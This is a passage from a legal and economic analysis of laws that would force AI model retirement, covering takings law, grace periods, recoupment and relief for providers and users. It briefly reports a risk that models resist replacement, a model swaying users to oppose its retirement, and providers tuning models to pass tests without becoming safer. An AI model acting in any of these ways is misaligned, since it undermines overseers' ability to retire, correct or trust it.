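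The Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to the seven barges it sent back to the trial court. Congress had fixed the retirement dates in the statute and given officials no discretion over them, so the barges lost value immediately. The trial judge had thought Maritrans needed to wait until it had sold, scrapped or refitted each one.

Claims against the federal government generally must be filed within six years. If Congress let existing models operate for seven more years, a provider that waited for the deadline could run out of time to sue before it had to retire its model. A state might allow less time to sue. If the law let a regulator grant exemptions or extensions, however, a court would usually expect the provider to apply for one before suing. A drafter could therefore reduce early lawsuits by creating a genuine exemption process, and postpone some by letting the regulator set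 the retirement dates.

### Payment, repeal and injunctions

A provider that proved a federal taking would normally recover money in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act. The award would be based on the value of what the government took, not on the provider's full training costs. Congress could respond by repealing the schedule or lengthening the grace period, but under *First English v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) the government would still owe payment for the period when the rule was a taking.

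*Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) lets an owner sue a city in federal court without first suing in state court. States are generally immune from suits for money in federal court, so a provider seeking compensation from a state would usually have to sue in that state's own courts. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), the Supreme Court let owners pursue their claim through a procedure available under Texas law and left open whether they could have sued directly under the Takings Clause if no such procedure had existed. The Court repeated that an owner's right to compensation arises as soon as a taking occurs (quoted in Libertarian Guide, *Supreme Court Issues Narrow Takings Clause Ruling in DeVillier v. Texas*).

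Providers would often prefer an injunction, since it would keep the model in service, but they are unlikely to get one on takings grounds alone. The clause lets the government take property if it pays, and the Supreme Court said in both *Monsanto* and *Knick* that courts should not block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. An injunction is more realistic if the provider cannot sue for compensation, for example because Congress has withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy or a state refuses to let its courts award payment.

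A provider could also seek an injunction on another ground, such as an agency's lack of authority. If it won, it might still be owed compensation for the time the model was offline. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit let landlords seek compensation for a federal eviction ban even though the Supreme Court had found that the agency probably had no power to impose it.

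Whether the provider can get an injunction or only money matters most for deletion, because the provider cannot undo a deletion if it later wins. A judge who saw a serious legal objection to the order would therefore have good reason to suspend deletion during the case, but might let the government keep the model offline.

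## Setting the length of the period

A provider's chance of winning compensation depends heavily on how long the law lets it keep selling the model. Courts have no formula for choosing the number of years. Cities have given every owner the same period, scaled the period to the cost or remaining life of the property, or decided each case separately.

American cities have little experience of amortising expensive property. Collins (2000), in *Methods of Determining Amortization Periods for Non-Conforming Uses*, cited a survey of 489 American cities in which 159 had amortisation programmes but only 27 had used them. Most of the uses that cities ended were signs, open yards and businesses in buildings that could serve another purpose.

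### The same period for everyone

A single period is the easiest to write and enforce. Officials do not need to see anyone's accounts, and every owner knows the date from the start.

Denver's 1971 ordinance based the amortisation period for a nonconforming sign on its replacement cost: two years for signs costing up to $3,000, three years up to $6,000, four years up to $15,000 and five years above that. In *Art Neon Co. v. the City and County of Denver* (1973), the Tenth Circuit upheld amortisation but struck down the scale because it found that replacement cost had nothing to do with the owner's position or the city's. The five-year maximum then applied to every sign, which gave owners of the cheapest signs three more years.

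Dobrow (1975), in *Constitutionality of Sign Amortization Ordinances*, objected that a flat period imposes the greatest loss on the owners who have invested most. The sign companies had told the court that an average sign lasted about 15 years, so the owner of a new one would lose two-thirds of its life. Dobrow also objected to the court's description of amortisation as "no more than notice", because a city could use it to end a business long before the owner had earned any return. This has been less of a concern since 1978, because courts applying the *Penn Central* test consider the owner's loss. For the same reason, *Art Neon* is now more useful for drafting a schedule than for deciding whether a government owes compensation.

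A flat period for AI would be unfair in a similar way. If a law gave every model two years from the day it passed, a provider that had just released a model costing billions would get the same time as one whose model had been on sale for three years. Counting the period from each model's release, with a minimum after the law passes, would remove much of the unfairness. It would still treat cheap and expensive models alike, but this matters less for models than for signs, because most hosted models leave service within a year or two whatever they cost.

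The Tenth Circuit also upheld a 30-day limit for flashing and moving signs. The owner could stop the movement and keep the sign, and the judges saw a clear link to safety. A retirement law could similarly give providers a month to switch off a dangerous feature, such as a model's ability to run code unsupervised, and much longer to withdraw the model.

### Periods scaled to cost or remaining life

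*Art Neon* does not rule out every scale. Denver erred by basing its scale on the price of a new sign, which does not show what the owner paid or still has to recover. According to Collins, Boulder, also in Colorado, used original cost and allowed three to seven years from installation. Dobrow noted that other courts had accepted periods based on the owner's initial investment or the property's remaining useful life.

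The amount an owner has left to recover can vary a good deal with the measure used. Collins valued one hypothetical building three ways and found that the owner had $75,000 to recover based on market value, $45,000 based on the owner's investment and $35,000 based on replacement cost. The gap would probably be wider for an AI model. Replacement cost would be very low, because developers can usually build a model of the same ability much more cheaply a year or two later. Market value would be hard to establish, because providers rarely sell the weights of their main models. The provider's own spending is the most usable figure, though the regulator would still have to decide whether to count failed experiments and research that also helps later models.

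Scaling the period to spending has a drawback that did not arise with signs. The most expensive models tend to be the most capable, so the law would give the longest periods to some of the models that worry legislators most. Providers would also have a reason to assign as much of their shared research costs as possible to a model facing retirement.

Remaining life avoids both problems but is hard to define for an AI model, because its weights do not wear out. A model's commercial life ends when customers leave or the provider wants the chips for something else, so the best evidence of remaining life is how long providers have kept similar models in service.

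Very long periods have failed in zoning. In 1956, Portland, Oregon, adopted periods of up to 60 years for commercial and industrial buildings and delayed their start by 15 years. Collins reported that long periods discouraged owners from maintaining their buildings, which worsened the effect on the neighbourhood. A provider that knows a model's retirement date might likewise stop paying for its security work early, so the law should require the provider to maintain safeguards until that date.

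### A separate decision for each owner

In *National Advertising*, the California Supreme Court said that each case "must be determined on its own facts". An owner facing a fixed period may therefore get an individual decision, but only by suing. Some cities assess each case themselves before setting the date.

Dallas set an amortisation period for a lead smelter. The company had invested $3 million by 1974, when the zoning changed, and the plant had a tax life of 14 years. Ten years later, four-fourteenths of the investment remained, or about $857,000. An expert put the industry's usual return at 15 per cent, or about $128,600 a year on that amount. The zoning board allowed six years and a Texas court upheld the period, according to Collins.

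The board divided the company's $857,000 investment by 15 per cent of itself, which gives 6.7 years for an investment of any size. In effect, it chose one period for the whole smelting industry. It then rounded that period down, which left the company about $86,000 short of recovering its investment. A regulator setting a period for an AI model should use the model's actual profit where it can.

In *Murmur*, another Dallas smelter case, the court refused to count pollution equipment that the owner installed after the zoning change, even though environmental regulations required it. This rule would be unwise to copy. If an AI provider could not count the cost of safety upgrades that regulators demanded after a retirement law passed, it would have good reason to do as little as possible.

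Individual decisions are more practical for AI than for billboards, because only a few companies run the largest hosted models. But a model could become obsolete before its hearing ended. The provider would also control most of the evidence, and competitors would complain if similar models got different retirement dates. The American Planning Association's model statute lets local governments use fixed periods, individual decisions or both. For AI, the best arrangement is probably a fixed period with a hearing for any provider that can show an unusually large unrecovered investment.

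### The recoupment formula

Collins gives a formula for an owner with a steady income:

n = log(1 − Pi/A) ÷ log(1/(1 + i))

Here n is the number of years, P is the investment still to recover, A is annual income and i is the return the owner requires. Collins's example is a car repair shop with $114,285 to recover, an income of $30,000 a year and a required return of 15 per cent. The formula gives about six years, but Collins's text gives four, which is roughly how long the shop would need to recover its investment with no return.

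An AI model's income is rarely steady, so a regulator would need a more general version. In words, the period is the shortest time in which discounted future gross profit, plus the model's remaining value, covers the investment not yet recovered. In symbols, it is the smallest n for which:

G₁/(1 + r) + G₂/(1 + r)² + … + Gₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + Vₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ ≥ U

U is the unrecovered investment, and G₁, G₂ and so on are the gross profits in each future month. Vₙ is what the model is still worth to the provider after retirement, for example as a source of training data for its successor. The monthly discount rate is r.

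### GPT-5's four months as flagship

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a useful example because outsiders have estimated what it earned. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship. The version revised in March 2026 puts OpenAI's revenue at about $6 billion and the cost of computing to serve users at about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. If all of that counts as investment in GPT-5, the company still had $3 billion to recover when GPT-5.2 replaced it in December.

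Gross profit had averaged $0.5 billion a month. Ignoring discounting and remaining value, OpenAI would need another 6 months to recover the $3 billion if profit stayed at that level. If profit started at $0.5 billion and fell by 10 per cent a month, it would need 9 months. If profit fell by 20 per cent a month, OpenAI would never recover the money, because its further profits would total no more than $2.5 billion.

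These rates of decline are illustrative. A discount rate of 1 per cent a month would lengthen the two finite periods to 7 and 10 months. Remaining value could matter more. If the old models were worth $1 billion to OpenAI for building new ones, the company would recover its investment in 8 months even if profit fell by 20 per cent a month.

The financial figures cover everything OpenAI sold in those months, including GPT-4o and ChatGPT subscriptions, so they overstate what GPT-5 earned by itself. The research figure is also uncertain, because earlier models contributed to GPT-5 and some of the spending will help later ones. Sevilla and colleagues chose four months as a cautious starting point.

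The definition of profit matters even more. After the costs of staff, marketing and administration, the bundle's estimated margin was roughly break-even, ranging from a 30 per cent loss to a 10 per cent profit. On that measure, the recoupment period could be endless. Gross profit seems the better choice for a retirement schedule, because most of those costs would continue if the provider withdrew one model and kept selling the rest.

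Company-wide figures also cannot show how quickly one model's earnings decline. OpenAI's monthly gross profit rose to about $0.6 billion in December 2025 and $0.7 billion in February 2026, after GPT-5.2 was released. Some of that profit may have come from customers who switched from GPT-5 to the newer model. A regulator would need the provider's records of use and revenue for each model.

### What the model would have earned anyway

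Competition can keep a developer from recouping its spending on a model even if no law retires the model. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short time at the top to rivals, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

A law that let every provider keep its model deployed until it had recovered its costs would protect providers from competition, and the least successful models would stay deployed longest. A fairer baseline is what the model would have earned without the law.

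Suppose OpenAI would otherwise have gone on selling the bundle for another 24 months, and a law allowed only 12. With the same starting profit of $0.5 billion a month, the results would be:

| Monthly gross profit | Time to recover $3 billion | Profit over 24 months without the law | Profit lost because of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 6 months | $12 billion | $6 billion (50%) |
| Falls by 10% a month | 9 months | $4.6 billion | $1 billion (22%) |
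| Falls by 20% a month | Never | $2.5 billion | $0.16 billion (6%) |

The law causes the smallest loss to the provider that never recovers its investment, whose main problem is that customers are leaving. The provider with steady profit recovers its investment in half the time allowed but loses $6 billion of future income. Zoning courts have mostly been unsympathetic to claims for lost future income, although a court applying *Penn Central* would count it as economic impact.

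A provider would have the strongest complaint if it was on course to recover its investment but had to retire the model before it could. A legislature can mostly avoid this by setting a period that lasts until the provider has recovered its investment or until the model would have left the market anyway, whichever comes first.

A provider may also lose less than the profit the retired model would have earned. Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. If a provider can use the same chips to sell a newer model at a similar profit, the law costs it only the difference between the two profits.

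Providers could try to inflate the baseline by announcing long-term plans for an old model. Regulators should therefore give more weight to commitments made before anyone proposed the law and to how long each provider kept its earlier models.

### How long providers keep models in service

Providers publish many of those dates. Several recent Claude models ran for 12 to 14 months on Anthropic's own services, counting from the date in each model's name. Anthropic now lists dates before which it does not expect to retire its newest models, usually about a year after release.

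OpenAI has tended to keep models for longer. It plans to remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after launch, so it will have sold access for a year after GPT-5 stopped being its flagship. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. But it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it plans to retire in January 2027.

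Google is less predictable. It gave more than three months' notice before closing Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 11 days for a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. In September 2026 it said it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". On 2 November it gave 29 days' notice that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to a newer model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements.

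Microsoft already runs something close to a retirement schedule on its Foundry platform, which sells access to models from many developers. It normally sets a model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, stops accepting new customers for that model after 12 months and refuses all requests for extensions. Some developers set a shorter life, and Microsoft's June 2026 list of retirement dates gave several newer OpenAI models only 12 months.

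| Provider | Examples of time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 12 months; Claude Opus 4, 13 months; Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14 months; Claude Haiku 3, 25 months | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 16 months; o3, 20 months; GPT-4o (August 2024 version), 29 months, all as scheduled | Normally 6 months; 3 months for specialised versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
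| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 months; Gemini 3.7 Flash, 8 weeks before Google replaced it | From 11 days to more than 3 months in the cases above |
| Microsoft | Usually 12 to 18 months | Date set at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before |

Some models last much longer, such as several embedding models that Google Cloud plans to close in April 2027 after about three years. An embedding model turns text or images into lists of numbers that a search system can compare. A deployer that switches to an incompatible model has to reprocess its whole stored collection, which helps explain the longer life.

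These dates are good evidence of what the market expects, but they do not show that each provider recovered its investment. Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks because it had a better product to offer the same customers. That withdrawal would not justify a law forcing a company with no replacement to retire its only model after eight weeks.

A retirement law would also need to define "in service". OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after release, but plans to sell it through the API until April 2027. It may also let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's public shutdown date, so the law would need to specify whether that private access must end as well.

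A limit of two years from release would leave most of these models' retirement dates unchanged. That makes the limit easy to defend in court, but it may also restrict how much the law reduces risk.

### Time for deployers to test a replacement

Recoupment concerns the provider's money. Deployers need time for a different reason, which is that a new model may behave differently in their products.

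Changing the model's name in the code can take a minute, but the new model may write longer answers, leave out a field that other software depends on, or use tools in a different order, all without producing an error message. News.baeke.info (2026) reports that Microsoft has published a six-phase process for such changes, and it warns that users may notice problems before monitoring systems do.

There seem to be no good public measurements of how long this work takes. Microsoft's policy is a reasonable substitute because its customers include many large organisations. Microsoft makes the replacement model available for testing about 90 days before it retires the old one. Customers of its separate government cloud get only about 30 days there, although they can start testing earlier on the commercial version.

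Notice is much less useful if deployers have no stable model to move to. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked what to do about models that Google was due to retire in June 2026 when the newer ones were still previews. Google eventually kept the old models available until December. A legal schedule would be harder to change, so it should guarantee deployers a minimum testing period that starts only when a suitable stable replacement is on sale.

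Some providers automatically send requests for an old model to a new one. This prevents an outage, but the deployer's product then runs on a model the deployer may not have tested. That may be acceptable for a shopping assistant, but a hospital might prefer the software to stop. Microsoft lets many customers choose whether to switch or stop, and a retirement law could require every provider to offer that choice.

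Deployers that have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own data) have more work to do. Microsoft keeps fine-tuned versions of some models running for a year after the original retires, while OpenAI closes them on the same date. OpenAI will also stop accepting new training jobs on its self-service platform on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 is due to close, so some customers may have to find another way to customise a replacement.

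Medical device manufacturers could need years to replace a model. A manufacturer may have to get new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before making a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The agency can authorise some planned changes in advance, but the manufacturer still has to show that the new model works. As an illustration, if choosing and adapting a model took three months, clinical testing nine, review six and installation in hospitals another six, the change would take two years. A simple transcription tool would need much less time than software that helps to diagnose cancer.

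### Periods that look defensible

The periods below are inferences from the zoning cases, providers' practices and the testing needs described above. No court has approved any of them for AI. They assume that a regulator can act sooner against a dangerous model.

| Type of system | Period that looks defensible (inference) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preview model | 1 to 3 months after notice | Providers already warn customers that previews can end at short notice |
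| Hosted general-purpose model | 24 months from release, and at least 12 months after the law passes | Most providers retire such models sooner by choice |
| Hosted model that a deployer has fine-tuned | 6 to 12 months longer than the original model | The deployer may have to train and test a replacement |
| Embedding model | 3 years from release, and at least 18 months after the law passes | Deployers may have to process their stored data again |
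| Open-weight model on a commercial hosting service | 6 to 12 months after the law passes | The host usually did not pay for training and can run other models on the same machines |
| Model embedded in a consumer product | 3 to 5 years from the product's sale, or less if the maker supplies a tested update | The buyer has already paid for a working product |
| Model in a medical device | 2 to 3 years after a suitable replacement becomes available | Clinical testing, regulatory review and installation take time |

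## Sharing the loss fairly among providers, customers and the public

A longer amortisation period reduces the loss from a retirement law, but someone still has to bear the rest. The usual starting point for deciding who should bear it is *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipyard building boats for the navy had not paid its suppliers. Maine law gave the suppliers liens on the unfinished hulls, which let them claim payment out of the hulls' value. When the shipyard defaulted, the government took the hulls, and the suppliers could not enforce a lien against government property. The Supreme Court ruled for the suppliers by six votes to three, according to Ballotpedia's *ARMSTRONG et al. v. UNITED STATES (1960)*. It reasoned that the Takings Clause stops the government from making a few people bear burdens that "in all fairness and justice" belong to the public.

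Lawyers often quote this, but it gives no test for which burdens are public. A provider has a weak claim to have taxpayers cover the cost of withdrawing a model that endangers other people. The claim is stronger if the model is sound and was retired because other models of the same age are risky. The Yanceys, whose turkeys were healthy, had a similar case.

### Four arguments about paying for legal change

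Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, compared the cost of compensating owners with the cost of not compensating them. Settlement costs are the time and money needed to assess losses and pay compensation. They exclude the compensation itself, which only moves money from taxpayers to owners. Demoralisation costs are the distress of uncompensated owners and their sympathisers, plus the investment others hold back for fear of the same treatment. Michelman argued that the government should pay if settlement costs are the lower of the two, and otherwise leave the loss where it falls. If both exceed the net benefit of the measure, the government should drop it.

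Suppose a retirement law brings a net benefit of $100 million. If assessing the claims of six providers would cost $5 million and leaving them unpaid would cost $20 million in lost investment, the government should pay them. If 40,000 deployers also lost money and assessing their claims would cost $60 million, the government should probably not pay them individually, unless leaving them unpaid would cost more than that. Demoralisation also depends on how unexpected the loss is. A law that retired a model three months after release would worry many more investors than one that let most models reach the end of their normal service life.

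Under Michelman's separate test of fairness, refusing compensation is fair if the losers could see that a general practice of refusing it in such cases would serve people like them better in the long run than a practice of paying it. A provider might accept going uncompensated for a predictable two-year limit, since compensating every company for every new safety rule would leave the industry either heavily taxed or dangerous.

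In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) was much more sceptical of relief, arguing that the risk of a new law is in many respects like other business risks, which governments normally leave to the market. Compensation also gives companies less reason to anticipate new laws. For example, a provider might be deciding whether to spend $100 million on a model that would earn $130 million without a retirement law and $40 million with one. If the chance of such a law is 40 per cent, the model's expected earnings are $94 million, so the provider would not build it, or would build a version that could meet a stricter standard. If the government promised to make up any loss, the provider would expect $130 million either way and would build the original model.

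Adler, summarising the argument in *Legal Transitions*, pointed out that it assumes the new law is a good one. It also assumes that companies can insure themselves. Shavell (2024), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argued that insurance against legal change is mostly unavailable because one law affects many policyholders at once, and concluded that a new standard should usually be somewhat milder than it would be if companies could insure. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies can spread the risk anyway, but the founder of a small provider usually can't. *Uncompensated Takings* objects on different grounds, that compensation for a taking is not insurance, because an insurer pays for a fire it did not start, while the government would be paying for something it had chosen to do.

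*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) gives a reason to exempt some existing products from a new rule. A company that complied with the old rule has already prevented part of the harm, so the new rule prevents less additional harm, and changing an existing product costs money. Suppose a model with no safeguards would cause $50 million of harm a year, its existing safeguards cut that to $10 million, and a new standard would cut it to $4 million. Bringing the old model up to the new standard would prevent another $6 million of harm a year. If the change would cost $8 million and the model has one year left, the law should exempt it. The law should still cover new models if they can meet the standard for an extra $2 million.

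This is of limited help to providers. They released many models lawfully when no rule required safeguards, and a provider that added few has little past compliance to point to.

Serkin (2009), in *Existing Uses and the Limits of Land Use Regulations*, challenged the assumption that existing uses deserve special protection, arguing that neither the Takings Clause nor the Due Process Clause requires it and that owners who planned a future use can have relied on the old rules just as heavily. If two companies each spent $200 million on a model, and one released it in May while the other was about to release its own in June when a ban passed, it is hard to see why only the first should get a grace period. The best reason is probably that customers have already built products on the first model, but that is a reason to protect the customers rather than the company.

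None of the four would pay a provider simply because its model was lawful on the day it came out.

### Who would bear the loss

Large providers would often lose little, because most of their customers would move to the provider's next model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied code changes in public software projects that had used retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the changes that named a new model, roughly 70 per cent stayed with the same provider, 16 per cent kept it and added a second, and only 8 per cent switched to a different one. A small provider with only one model could lose nearly all its customers, because it would have no other model to offer them.

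Deployers have to do the work of switching, and many do it late. Kim estimated that projects made 82 per cent of their changes after the old model had shut down, with a median delay of 39 days across all changes. Some projects had kept running but given wrong answers, including one whose dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Reviewers classed 40 per cent of a sample of the late changes as repairs to working products, so not every late change meant that something had broken. Public projects may also be less well maintained than commercial ones.

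Longer notice seems to help. In Kim's data, doubling the notice was associated with roughly 60 per cent lower odds of a project switching late. But for one OpenAI preview model, projects made 97 per cent of the changes after its shutdown, despite six months' notice.

Moving to a new model takes far more work for some applications than for others. The median change added six lines of code for a simple application and nearly 700 for one built on a fine-tuned model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the retirement of GPT-4.1 mini would mean they had "wasted money and compute" on a customised version. The work gets faster with practice. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first move to a new model, and a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure.

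Much of this cost exists already. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, describes forced model changes about every 12 months. A 24-month legal limit would add few changes for a company in that position.

When a model is retired, researchers lose the ability to repeat earlier work that used it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 5,242 papers that used common models. For 42 per cent of them, the provider had withdrawn the model by the time the paper came out or planned to do so within two years. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that a third of papers using closed models depend on one that has already shut down. These losses came from voluntary retirements, but a law could make them harder to reverse.

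### What happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4o

The best-documented losses to ordinary users followed the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users, who protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. Business and education customers could keep using it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

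*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One person who used the model in a creative business called its removal "a huge blow". Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent cited the lack of an equal replacement. Both studies covered only posts with the campaign's hashtag, and Lai's came from 381 accounts, so they describe the campaigners better than they describe users in general.

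OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred the model's warmth. It adjusted the personality of later models in response. By January 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because people without a subscription could not choose the model. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

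The six months between the two withdrawals worked much like a grace period, though OpenAI had not planned it as one. Most users moved on, but some did not. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that in October 2026 a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights, without the training data or methods, so that it would not have to keep serving the model itself. When OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 the following month, fans complained that its replacement was worse (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

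A legislature should take these losses seriously, but users' attachment to a model is a poor reason to exempt it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Exempting well-loved models would also reward providers for encouraging dependence. Longer notice and a simple way to export past conversations would help users without creating that incentive.

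### Whether large providers would gain

Large providers might welcome a law that removed old models if smaller rivals competed by selling those models cheaply. Suppose 10,000 customers each pay a small provider $100 a month, and the cheapest suitable newer model costs $150 a month. The law would cost those customers a total of $6 million a year, some of which would become profit for larger companies.

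An age limit could also burden some providers more than others. A 24-month limit would barely affect Anthropic but would affect OpenAI more, because OpenAI tends to keep models on sale for longer. A small provider that can afford to train a model only every three years would suffer most.

The advantage will probably be limited. The cost of building a model of a given ability tends to fall quickly, so a cheap new model may soon replace a cheap old one. Companies that host other developers' open-weight models can often switch to a newer one without paying for training. A start-up whose first model is new might even gain customers from established companies.

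No study appears to have measured how a retirement law would affect competition. Kim's finding that few customers switch provider is the closest evidence, but it comes from large companies that chose their own retirement dates and had replacements ready. Before voting, legislators could publish a list of the models a proposed cut-off would remove and each company's share of the affected sales. A cut-off that removed mostly small companies' models would need a particularly good safety reason, and a court would probably ask for one too.

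### Tools for relief

A law could soften the loss in several ways. The costs and risks below are inferences.

| Tool | Whom it helps most | Main cost | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade in place of withdrawal | Providers whose models need better safeguards | Engineering and testing | Tuning a model to pass the test without making it safer |
| Hardship hearing | Providers with a recent, expensive model | Officials' time, and delay | Inflating the investment, or appealing to gain time |
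| Longer period for small firms | Providers with one model | The risk continues for longer | Selling a large company's model through a small one |
| Research exemption | Researchers | Running old models for few users | Calling commercial work research |
| Preservation of weights | Researchers, and providers that later win in court | Storage and protection from theft | Keeping the weights but refusing all access |
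| Choice between payment and more time | Providers, or deployers if the law includes them | Public money or continued risk | Keeping an unwanted model on sale to collect payment |

An upgrade route is usually the best of these options when the problem is fixable, because it reduces the danger as well as the loss. Maritrans similarly kept barges in service by adding second hulls. Upgrading does not help if the weakness lies in the weights and the provider would have to retrain the model.

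A hardship hearing could apply the recoupment formula to a provider's own accounts. Masur and Nash (2010) noted in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* that scholars had paid little attention to which institution should decide on relief. It would be reasonable for the legislature to set the grounds for relief and a maximum extension, and for the regulator to decide individual cases. If the legislature decided each case itself, companies with good lobbyists would probably do best.

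Longer periods for small firms are harder to justify on safety grounds, because a small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The law should at least count the revenue of affiliated firms when determining which firms are small, and drop the extra time for models linked to serious incidents.

Anthropic already uses one of these tools, preserving model weights, though no law requires it to. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: the value of particular models to users, the needs of researchers, the risk that models will behave badly to avoid replacement, and the more speculative possibility that retirement matters to the models themselves. It also interviews each model before retirement and keeps a record.

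Preserving a model costs little and keeps other options open, but it gives nobody outside the company a right to use the model. Providing access is more expensive, and Anthropic found that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. As an exception, it kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it in January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use it, and others can request access through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

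A legal version would need to survive the provider's bankruptcy, perhaps by placing a copy of the weights with a secure public archive, though requiring a provider to hand over a copy could itself be a taking. A research exemption could then make each old model available for a few weeks a year, which would be cheaper than running it continuously. This would not help studies that don't identify the version they used. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* found that only 14 per cent of references to major providers' models named an exact version.

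Federal pesticide law provides a precedent for compensation. From 1972, the government had to compensate anyone who still owned stocks of a pesticide if the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it as an imminent hazard and then cancelled its registration. The payment covered what the stock had cost, up to its market value, but not lost future sales. A manufacturer could lose its claim if it knew of facts showing that the product broke the rules and kept producing it without telling the agency.

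Congress narrowed the scheme in 1988. Farmers and other end users kept their right to payment, but manufacturers are now paid only if Congress specifically votes to fund the payment. Dealers generally have to seek a refund from the company that sold them the product.

An AI law could follow the same order of priority by reimbursing deployers for part of the cost of switching and paying providers nothing for lost sales, on the view that providers had more control over the risk and had profited from it. The hours a deployer spends switching are harder to check than a stock of pesticide, so a fixed sum for each type of product would probably work better than individual claims. Alternatively, the law could make large providers pay for help with switching, since they keep most of the customers.

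Texas lets owners facing amortisation choose between payment and time to keep operating. That choice would suit a dangerous model poorly, because a provider that chose time would leave the public exposed for longer. The law should therefore offer it only where the risk is low.

### How two tools would change one small provider's result

Larkfield is an invented company whose only model processes insurance claims. It has yet to recover $18 million of its investment. The model earns $1 million a month in gross profit and causes an expected $1.2 million a month in harm to people outside the company, through errors and fraud. A new law requires Larkfield to retire the model in 12 months, when it would otherwise have stayed on sale for another 30.

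The legislature is considering two kinds of relief. One would give small firms another nine months. The other would let Larkfield keep selling the model if, by the original deadline, it had added safeguards that cut the harm to $0.3 million a month. The safeguards would cost $4 million to build and $0.1 million a month to run. For simplicity, the figures leave out discounting and any such harm from the models customers would move to.

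| Rule | Larkfield's further profit | Compared with the $18 million to recover | Expected harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $30 million | $12 million over | $36 million |
| 12 months, no relief | $12 million | $6 million short | $14.4 million |
| 21 months | $21 million | $3 million over | $25.2 million |
| Upgrade at 12 months | $24.2 million | $6.2 million over | $19.8 million |

Either tool lets Larkfield recover its investment. Larkfield gains $9 million from the extra nine months, which cause $10.8 million more harm to other people, and $12.2 million from the upgrade, which causes $5.4 million more harm. The upgrade is worthwhile for Larkfield unless the safeguards cost more than $16.2 million to build, in which case it would do better to withdraw the model.

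Offering both tools together would be a mistake. Larkfield would take the extra nine months and upgrade only when they ended, which would raise its profit by $0.9 million and the harm to others by $8.1 million. The law should therefore reserve extra time for small firms that can show they have no affordable way to upgrade.

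## Judging whether scheduled withdrawal would reduce risk

The Larkfield figures left out something that could reverse the result. Its customers would still have insurance claims to process, and whatever they moved to would make mistakes too. To find out whether a retirement law makes people safer, a legislature has to estimate:

risk avoided = harm the old model would have caused after the deadline − harm from whatever replaces it − harm caused by the change itself

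Each amount is an expected value, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Each covers the period from the legal deadline to the date the provider would have withdrawn the model anyway.

With no relief, the law would end Larkfield's service 18 months early and prevent $21.6 million of expected harm from the old model. Suppose the replacement caused $0.5 million of harm a month and mistakes during the move caused another $2 million. The law would then reduce expected harm by a net $10.6 million. If the replacement were as harmful as the old model, the law would increase expected harm by $2 million. The replacement would have to be about 9 per cent safer than the old model for the law to break even.

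### What would happen without a law

A law avoids no risk by banning a model that has already gone, and providers already retire most hosted models within two years.

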